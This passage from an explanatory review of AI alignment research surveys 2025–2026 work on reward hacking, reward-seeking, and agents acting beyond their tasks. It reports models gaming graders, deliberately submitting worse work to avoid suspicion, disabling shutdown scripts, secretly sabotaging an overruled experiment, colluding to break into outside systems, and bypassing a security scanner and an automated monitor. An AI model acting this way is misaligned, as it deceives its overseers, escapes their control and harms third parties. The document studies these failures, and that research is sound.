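| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last set is the least like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. It worked as well as a set 28 times larger and did better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. The quality of the reasoning mattered most. Misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written statement of its values.

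Training directly on temptations like those in the test was much less useful, because it lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make problems harder to detect, because the test no longer reveals them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

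The researchers also concluded that RL on other tasks was probably not the source of the problem. Safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it hadn't prepared Claude for working with tools. When using tools, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from its pretraining data, in which stories about AI often end badly. It misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training it on documents about Claude's values and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though this material wasn't about blackmail.

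These gains survived a further round of RL, and the models kept improving. But that RL used environments meant to teach harmlessness, so it was a much easier test than a long run of coding tasks with flawed graders. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

In later work, Anthropic had AI agents invent and test training methods for ten different alignment failures. The best methods also helped in situations outside the training data and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But like the earlier work, this study did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive RL on other tasks.

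Jack Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, was more pessimistic in a December 2026 update on the team's priorities. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's overall judgement rather than an experimental result, but it doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, whose first attempt failed in the same way. Alignment training varies greatly in how widely it generalizes, and developers have mostly had to try a method to find out how far its effects extend.

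A model that already behaves well most of the time has more room to get worse than to get better, so the sizes of the good and bad effects aren't comparable. The fact that 6,000 examples were enough to corrupt GPT-4o therefore doesn't show that bad behaviour spreads more easily than good. Corruption may also be easy to reverse. The OpenAI researchers who studied toxic characters found that a few hundred good examples could largely restore a misaligned model.

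### Does the cheating come from RL itself?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, shows large differences in how often frontier developers' models cheat. If RL by itself made models cheat, all of these developers' models should cheat a lot. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and measures how often they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

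| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Comparisons between models from the same company are especially informative. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic and Google probably didn't achieve this by doing less RL. They may have repaired their graders or improved their alignment training. The figures are imprecise, with a margin for Claude Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but that can't explain a range across models from under 1 per cent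 to over 60 per cent.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking challenges, and 21 of the models cheated. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of successful attempts involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Detailed rules and a warning about the consequences cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but they made four models cheat more. Vaid found that Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Automated counts can miss cases too, and UK AISI treats the results of its cheating monitor as lower bounds.

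On this evidence, how much a model cheats depends on the graders, the rest of its training and the situation, not on RL alone. Developers can change all three, but they have to keep doing so. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

A low rate of cheating on Gray Swan's test also doesn't show a model's motive, because a reward-seeking model that expects graders to penalise cheating would score well too.

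## 2025 to 2026: whether varied training produces models that pursue reward itself

A model that behaves well only because it expects a grader to check might behave differently when nobody is checking. Turner had argued that training was unlikely to make reward a network's goal, whereas Cotra expected training to favour models that try to score well with the grader. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to work out under what conditions RL would produce reward-seeking, and began to measure it in real models.

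### How a motive gains influence

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from Turner's point that training strengthens the computations that led to reward. A pattern of thought therefore gains influence if the behaviour it causes earns a high reward. A pattern has a lot of influence if, in many situations, the model would act very differently without it.

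Some of these patterns are motivations, which favour actions that the model expects to lead to a particular result. The result could be long-term power or high reward, or something as small as a closing bracket after every opening one. A model can therefore have motivations in this sense without any long-term goal.

Mallen and Shlegeris's main example is a coding agent whose reward in each training episode is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. The reward determines which patterns of thought are strengthened in training, and so which ones will influence the agent after its release. They draw these causes and effects as a graph and ask, for each possible motivation, whether acting on it in training would help that motivation keep its influence on the agent.

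Imagine a task with ten tests, one of which wrongly expects an incorrect answer, and a reward model that gives up to five points. An agent that only wants to do what the user intended might pass nine tests and get four points from the reward model, making 13. Agents with quite different motivations could get all 15:

- A reward-seeker works out what the tests and the reward model will accept, and provides it.
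- A schemer wants something it can achieve only after release, such as a huge number of paperclips. It writes the same code as the reward-seeker, because a low score could cost it its influence.
- An agent with a mixture of local habits has learned to make every visible test pass and to write the kind of summary that the reward model likes. It doesn't need any concept of reward.

Training does not distinguish between these agents, but it will reinforce all of them more than the agent that did what the user wanted. Better graders would reduce that agent's disadvantage, but Mallen and Shlegeris expect good grading to become harder as developers train models on more difficult tasks.

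Whether a motivation survives training can also depend on what the agent can do. An agent might want a high number in the log file where developers record its rewards. If it can edit the file, it may do so without affecting the reward that the training program uses, in which case training won't strengthen the motivation. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, and training will strengthen the motivation.

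### Behaviour after release

Reward-seekers belong to a wider class that Mallen and Shlegeris call fitness-seekers. A fitness-seeker wants influence after release, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. Developers could distinguish a model that wants reward from one that wants influence by credibly offering high reward for harmful behaviour. The reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew developers would then try to train the tendency away, whereas the influence-seeker would decline so that it wasn't found out.

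After release, a reward-seeker would probably keep behaving as if a grader were present, even though there may be no reward to get. It couldn't be sure that training had ended, and developers might in fact still be training it. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore consider fitness-seekers easier to control than schemers, which would probably try to gain power to serve a long-term goal. They don't rule out that fitness-seekers could behave strangely in new situations or overpower people.

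Models driven by a mixture of habits are the hardest to predict. Many would act much as they did in training, as today's models mostly do, but some combinations of habits would incline a model to seize power if it had the chance. So a developer who sees an agent exploit a faulty test learns little about what a more capable agent with the same training would do.

Local habits have a disadvantage when training is varied. An agent in a new environment may not yet have a habit that works there, but may still be able to work out what would score well. RL will then strengthen whatever general motivation led it to do so, such as reward-seeking or scheming. But if developers use only a few kinds of grader, however many tasks they build, one habit for each kind could be enough, and the general motivation would have no advantage.

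### Earlier training, developers and reflection

Whether a model ends up with a motivation depends only partly on how much reward it leads to in training. Many current models probably finish RL without learning certain kinds of reward hacking that would have scored well, because they never tried them. Mallen and Shlegeris think pretraining still substantially affects models' behaviour after RL, but they expect this effect to weaken as developers do more RL.

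Other considerations conflict. Counting arguments favour schemers, but speed favours reward-seekers, which need less reasoning, and favours local habits even more. A schemer that did nothing but pursue reward throughout training might also lose its original goal, as Carlsmith's brick-stacker might come to care about bricks. The order of events could matter too, since an agent caught trying a crude hack early in training may never try a subtle version that would have worked.

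Developers add another kind of selection when they test a model, change its training and decide whether to release it. A reward-seeker that behaved harmfully when offered reward for doing so would do badly at this stage, but a competent schemer has a strong reason to pass such tests. Developers who keep adjusting the training until the results look good may also end up with a model that behaves well only in tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

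The behavioural selection model does not predict the effects of reflection, which may be its most important omission. An AI that reasoned at length about its own aims, or exchanged written memories with its copies, could develop preferences that have little to do with what training rewarded. Current theories about this are speculative.

### A toy model of variety

*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, uses a small mathematical model to examine how variety affects reward-seeking. It sorts a language model's attempts at a task into two kinds, those in which the model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it relies on habits that suit the particular environment. Three quantities describe the model's state:

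- p is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking.
- s, the reward-seeking skill, is the average reward for reward-seeking attempts.
- l, the local skill, is the average reward for the others.

The expected reward is then

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l.

The difference s − l is the skill gap. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the toy model represents each by a number that can take any value and converts it with an S-shaped curve. For example, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where a higher z means more reward-seeking. In the same way, x determines s, and y determines l. The equations below are a reconstruction from the essay's description, and assume that training moves each number in the direction that raises R:

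- rate of change of z = p(1 − p)(s − l)
- rate of change of x = a_s × p × s(1 − s)
- rate of change of y = a_l × (1 − p) × l(1 − l)

The learnabilities a_s and a_l set how fast each skill improves with practice. Reward-seeking skill improves only in the share p of attempts that use it, and local skill improves only in the remaining attempts.

Suppose a single environment has both learnabilities equal to 1 and starts with p = 0.01, s = 0.8 and l = 0.4. Reward-seeking gets twice as much reward as local habits but is rare. At first z rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.004, while y rises at 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.238, which is 60 times faster. Local habits get nearly all the practice, so they improve long before reward-seeking can spread. If s is held at 0.8 for simplicity, p has risen only from 1 to 1.01 per cent by the time l reaches 0.8. Local habits then get more reward, and reward-seeking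 declines.

Reward-seeking can still prevail over local habits in a single environment if those habits improve slowly enough. It can also prevail without a head start if the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough to overtake them.

More environments change the result if reward-seeking transfers better than local skill. Suppose the model trains on N identical environments at once, every increase in reward-seeking carries over fully to all the others, and local skills don't carry over at all. Then z changes N times as fast, and the equation for y stays the same. With the same starting values, the calculation gives:

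| Environments | Reward-seeking attempts when local skill reaches 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 3.2% |
| 70 | 21% |
| 75 | 90% |
| 80 | over 99.9% |

Going from 50 environments to 80 takes the model from almost no reward-seeking to almost pure reward-seeking, although each environment is the same as before. This would be an abrupt change in disposition caused by a gradual change in training. A developer who measured 3 per cent reward-seeking with 50 environments would have little reason to expect it.

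The threshold depends heavily on how common reward-seeking is at the start. In this example, where p starts at 1 per cent, it takes about 73 environments for half the attempts to become reward-seeking. If p starts at 0.1 per cent, it takes about 710, and at 0.01 per cent about 7,100. *Physics of RL* reports the same general pattern, with the required number of environments plotted against the starting probability forming a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. Reward-seeking can therefore start out very rare and still take over if there are enough environments.

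How well reward-seeking transfers between environments matters just as much. If only a tenth of each increase in reward-seeking carried over to the other environments, the threshold would rise from 73 to about 720. If local skills transferred as well as reward-seeking, adding identical environments would not change which one won. The essay also simulated up to 10,000 different environments, and reward-seeking again rose with variety, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than the direct skills.

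That condition may not hold, because general competence could gain as much from variety as reward-seeking does. Surge AI's models learned to check their work on one set of tasks and did the same on others, and checking work doesn't require thinking about graders. One reader of the essay made a similar point about arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and isn't reward-seeking. Another reader wanted the toy model to include the effort of learning a skill. If reward-seeking needs the local skill anyway, a model may do better to keep improving that skill than to reason about graders.

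*Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, among them that practice with local habits does not improve the reward-seeking skill. It probably would, and reward-seeking would then take over more easily. The essay also assumes that transfers from different environments simply add up, and that every attempt is either wholly reward-seeking or wholly local habit. It proposes testing the theory on small language models whose skill gaps and transfer researchers can measure or even set. Researchers could then check whether, with more environments, reward-seeking can start from a lower probability and still take over.

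Related work supports parts of this picture. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation for RLVR:

change in π(i|Q) = η × π(i|Q) × f(i) + noise.

Here π(i|Q) is the probability that the model gives answer i to prompt Q, and η is the learning rate. The term f(i) adds up the effects of rewards for answers to all training prompts, including prompts other than Q. The noise comes from the random sampling of prompts and answers during training. The equation implies that the probability of a likely answer changes faster than that of a rare one with the same f(i), and that practice on one problem can affect answers to another. It doesn't show that reward-seeking in particular will have a large f(i).

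Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also finds that the outcome depends a lot on the strategies a model has when RL begins, and describes the process as "rich-get-richer". Developers could therefore influence the outcome by making reward-seeking rarer before RL starts, as well as by changing the environments.

### Measuring the pressures on a trait

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and six co-authors published in December, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait, meaning an aspect of a model's behaviour, more or less common during RL.

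Separating the pressures would help developers choose a remedy. If a model starts to mention graders more often, it may be because thinking about graders earned it more reward, or because it learned to write longer reasoning, which happens to include more mentions of graders. A developer might repair the graders in the first case, but that would do little in the second.

Van der Weij and co-authors, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the decomposition on real training in several RL pipelines. These tests can show whether the framework correctly accounts for how traits changed in those runs, but they don't settle whether reward-seeking would have the advantage the toy model requires when models are trained in a frontier developer's environments.

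### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurement of reward-seeking so far. It compares two copies of the same model that were given opposite beliefs about the grader. If the model acts on its beliefs about the grader, the two copies should behave differently.

Some of the beliefs concerned Python code. A programmer can build a list with a for-loop or with a more compact form called a list comprehension, and the choice is mostly a matter of style. The researchers trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants for-loops. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used comprehensions. Højmark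 and colleagues define the result as

grader gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, leadership wants loops) − rate(grader wants loops, leadership wants comprehensions).

If the copies used comprehensions 70 and 30 per cent of the time, the gap would be 40 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership's would have a negative gap.

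The comparison needs two parties with opposing wishes. If the documents mentioned only a grader that liked comprehensions, the model might use more of them because it had just read about them or assumed that users liked them too. The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test, and then do whatever it thought the real evaluator wanted. In one such case, a model decided to follow the user's wishes because it expected graders to reward that.

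Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints, none of which had received safety training, from an RL run meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3. Across 14 coding evaluations and three choices of style, the model often sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, and did so more as RL went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and a fictional EU law, the gap stayed small and changed relatively little, so the model was not just becoming more obedient to whichever authority the documents described.

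A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it couldn't complete its coding task without that tool. One copy had learned that graders reward completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
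|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. The same pattern appeared in a second evaluation, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after reading that graders reward completing the task (87 per cent). The belief that graders reward honesty had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 9 per cent. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, whatever the grader supposedly wanted. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

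The 9 per cent is also less reassuring than it looks, because the late checkpoint kept its promise when it believed that graders would reward this. If that belief changed, it could stop being honest. A developer who tested only the second copy would have seen a mostly honest model.

### Reasoning about graders

Sometimes a model's written reasoning shows its motive clearly. In one test, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint reasoned about the grader and answered 4. In another test, a model added unrelated text-processing code because a hidden grading file checked for it. The researchers chose these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how common such reasoning is.

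On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would therefore miss some cases, and could also mistake a model for reward-seeking when it discussed a grader but then did what the user asked.

Other developers' models reason about graders too. Højmark and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic in which a version of Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic also monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and, according to Højmark and colleagues, detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled RL episodes.

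Grader awareness is weaker evidence than reward-seeking, because a model can know it is being graded and still be motivated by something other than the grade. Anthropic also tried suppressing grader awareness inside a later model. This mostly changed the model's style and presentation, and caused no large increase in bad behaviour, which is some evidence that its good behaviour didn't depend on awareness of being graded.

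### How far to trust the measurement

The researchers checked their method on models whose tendencies they knew more about. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had independently trained two open models to cheat on coding tasks. The training raised the average grader gap from 33 points to 86 in one of them, which was based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The gap rose much less in the other, consistent with Redwood's view that this model had absorbed the cheating less deeply. The documents about graders never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the result suggests that learning to cheat also made them more responsive to graders in general.

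Højmark and colleagues also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided most strongly with the party it had learned to flatter. The method can therefore detect loyalty to someone other than the grader, which makes the o3 result more convincing.

The o3 result comes from a single RL run. The researchers measured several checkpoints but didn't repeat the run with fewer environments, so they can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more RL. The run also didn't include safety training, so the model people use may behave differently. Reward-seeking can also depend on context. A model might reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training but rely on ordinary habits of politeness in conversation.

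*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an early attempt to find the effect in another model. This course project applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no tendency to side with the grader. This is good evidence that RLVR doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking. But Olmo 3 and o3 are different models with different training, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference was responsible.

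The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that satisfies graders to protect some other goal. Both would change their behaviour if their beliefs about the grader changed. Only the second is a schemer, and it would stop satisfying graders once they could no longer affect its goal. Starting conditions appear to matter here too. In *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026), RL amplified oversight-dependent behaviour in a model that had been given certain traits beforehand, while a control model without those traits mostly did not show it.

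## 2025 to 2026: models acting beyond their tasks, and how fast this came

If RL gave language models lasting goals, the models should pursue the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described, such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. Researchers began testing for this in 2025. In 2026 they also had real cases to study, because models under evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

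### Tests for instrumental goals

Yufei He and co-authors built the InstrumentalEval benchmark for *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). In one of their early experiments, a model they had told to make money tried to copy itself. They expected models trained directly with RL, such as OpenAI's o1, to pursue instrumental goals more often than models trained on human feedback. But comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of RL, because the models differ in many other ways.

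Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by following a single model through its training. They gave the benchmark's 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, running extra copies of the model, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. Another model judged whether each answer expressed instrumental reasoning.

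| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final release | 11.8% |

Most of the rise came before RLVR began, and the further rise to step 200 could be chance, since each task is worth 1.3 percentage points. The later fall is much too large to be chance. A version of the model with 32 billion weights also scored lower after RLVR, falling from 35.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent. These falls are good evidence that more RL does not always mean more instrumental reasoning. However, a second judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. The test also measures what a model writes about a described situation, which may differ from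 what it would do.

The wording of the instructions also matters a great deal. *InstrumentalEval*'s standard instructions tell the model that it has no human oversight and should achieve its goal at all costs. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, an unfinished personal research post, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 55 per cent of the time with these instructions and 78 per cent with a short, neutral one. When the instructions cast it as an executive assistant at a company, the rate was 40 per cent, and adding phrases about long-term goals and agency raised it to 50 per cent. In the assistant role, the model also mentioned far more often that it might be in a test. If a model carried a goal from one situation to another, its answers shouldn't depend this much on the wording, so these scores are weak evidence for the second of the four links,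 that general skill comes with persistent goals.

### Shutdown and sabotage

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether models would let someone switch them off. While working through simple maths problems, each model received a warning that its computer would shut down before it had finished. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, it disabled the script much more often.

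Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the model had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions and still found resistance, which reached 97 per cent of runs in one condition. It also found that the rate depended heavily on how clearly the instructions were worded and where they appeared.

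The reply weakens the case that o3 wanted to survive, but it doesn't make the result harmless. Omohundro's chess robot resisted being unplugged so that it could keep playing chess, and a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems does much the same on a small scale. In both cases somebody else supplied the goal. The experiments don't support the claim that a model would want to stay switched on after the problems were done.

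In 2026, Hopman and co-authors looked for scheming in more realistic settings, using instructions taken from real agent products. They found very little, even where scheming would have helped the agent. Passages written to encourage scheming could produce a lot of it, but small changes to the setting could remove most of it.

Researchers who search for bad behaviour can still find it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put 12 models into a fictional AI company whose researchers planned to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. Each model learned from the company's files that it had objected to the plan and that the project leader had overruled it. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment and presented it as a success. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, although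 many of them blocked or altered the work and told the team.

These models acted against an explicit decision by the people in charge, so the result is relevant to conflict between a system's goals and what people want. But the scenario supplied the objection as part of the model's history. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Lynch and colleagues caution that they developed the scenario by looking for failures in particular models, so it can't show how often this would happen in ordinary work.

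### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, without direction from any person, they found ways to communicate, reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets) and obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

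OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate for six days, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Ajeya Cotra, who had imagined the model Alex in 2022, was one of the three. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

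The trouble began with tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. Each task asked an agent to obtain a secret piece of text by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret text without exploiting the flaw, but they had read a paper about the benchmark and believed that a scorer would examine their work and reject any answer obtained this way.

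The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the agents could already have passed by submitting the answers they had. Because they were mistaken about the grader, they kept working for days on an attack that could not raise their score. This resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured, although here nobody had controlled what the agents believed.

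Some of the agents' actions are harder to explain as attempts to raise their own scores. Agents volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results would help others. Some put their tasks aside to gain access and collect information that might be useful to the group. Wijk and colleagues think this was partly because the agents tended to help other agents in general. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, even though agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their instructions. A few refused. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code but continued after another agent sent it the word "GO". Vaid's agents also became much more willing to cheat when something in their environment appeared to allow it.

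This is strong evidence that models have the skill to do harm and, in a badly secured environment, the opportunity. The agents' behaviour also clearly conflicted with what OpenAI wanted. The evidence for persistent goals is weaker. The agents pursued an aim for days, through many changes of plan, and gathered resources, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. But the aim came from the evaluation, and nobody has shown that they would have carried it into another task. The breach suggests that pursuing a goal can cause serious harm even if the goal is short-lived and came from outside the system.

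OpenAI's review of its training gives some reason to blame RL. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased, and OpenAI thinks it began when agents generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. These would be cases of transfer from RL to behaviour outside the task, but OpenAI did not compare the run with one that lacked the faulty environments or the multi-agent training.

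In a test OpenAI built afterwards, models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they worked under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The outside investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and its three researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of the records. They found several errors in its analysis and think there are probably others.

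### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, and searched about 481 million records without finding another of similar severity.

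The same outside company had built all four evaluations. The company told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it later entered a security company's database.

Anthropic first thought the models had believed they were in a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Researchers restarted the model from different points in the record and made it clearer each time that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked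 much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic calls the problem recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination and no attempt to hide what the models had done. The incidents are therefore evidence that a model's conduct can conflict with people's wishes, but not that the model has a goal of its own. Less reassuringly, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers said that no outsider would see its answers, and its reasoning was persuasive enough to mislead one of Anthropic's automated monitors.

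Anthropic also looked for a cause in training but got a different result from OpenAI. Biased reasoning appeared in RL runs but did not become more common as training continued, and adding environments meant to teach good behaviour reduced it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Developers can apparently make models less reckless as they become more capable, though 30 per cent is still very high, and a simulation may not predict well what the models would do on the real internet.

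### A model that kept trying

The models in those incidents had instructions to attack something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar persistence in more ordinary work. It concerns a model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods, and that had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model often looked for a way around restrictions on what it could access, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

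In one case, the model improved a method for training small language models quickly. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to an internal chat system, but contributors to the public project were instructed to submit results on its website. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions and then submitted its results there. In another case, it bypassed a security scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI paused internal access, added monitoring of whole sessions rather than single actions, and then restored limited access.

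Forgetting was part of the explanation. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. A model can break a rule it has forgotten without having a goal that conflicts with it. But the scanner case can't have been simple forgetting, because the model described the safeguard while evading it.

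Ordinary users report much the same thing. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An automated classifier labelled 43.4 per cent of them as overeagerness and only 6.0 per cent as reward hacking, and it rated 3.4 per cent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to write about some failures than others, so they can't show how often agents misbehave. They do suggest that users outside laboratories are familiar with agents that do more than they were asked.

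### Why training may reward acting without checking

Training a system to maximize average reward may make violations like these more likely. *TAP* (2026) explains how this could happen in one common situation, where an agent can either act at once or first check that the action is safe. Checking takes effort and the action is usually safe anyway, so acting at once earns a higher average reward.

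Increasing the penalty for violations does little under GRPO, because the method scales each group's rewards by how much they vary. Suppose an agent earns 1 for acting at once and succeeding, 0.9 for checking first, and −1 for a violation. A hypothetical group of eight attempts contains four immediate successes, three checks and one violation. The last two rows show a group with five immediate successes, three checks and no violations.

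| Attempt | Advantage, penalty of 1 | Advantage, penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | −2.64 | −2.65 |
| Immediate success, same group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Check, same group | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Immediate success, group with no violation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Check, group with no violation | −1.29 | −1.29 |

Making the penalty eight times larger hardly changes the violation's advantage, because the standard deviation grows with the penalty. Together, the three checks receive an advantage of 0.87 in the first group, or 1.08 with the larger penalty, and −3.87 in the second. Groups with a violation would therefore have to outnumber the others by more than three to one before training favoured checking. *TAP* reports that in an experiment with penalties four and eight times larger, most episodes in risky settings still ended in a violation and the agent rarely checked. It proposes giving the worst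 outcomes more weight than an average does.

Training can also make violations rare without eliminating them. In the mathematical model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), people never reward a certain action, and the chance that the agent takes it after n experiences of the situation is

α / (α + β + n).

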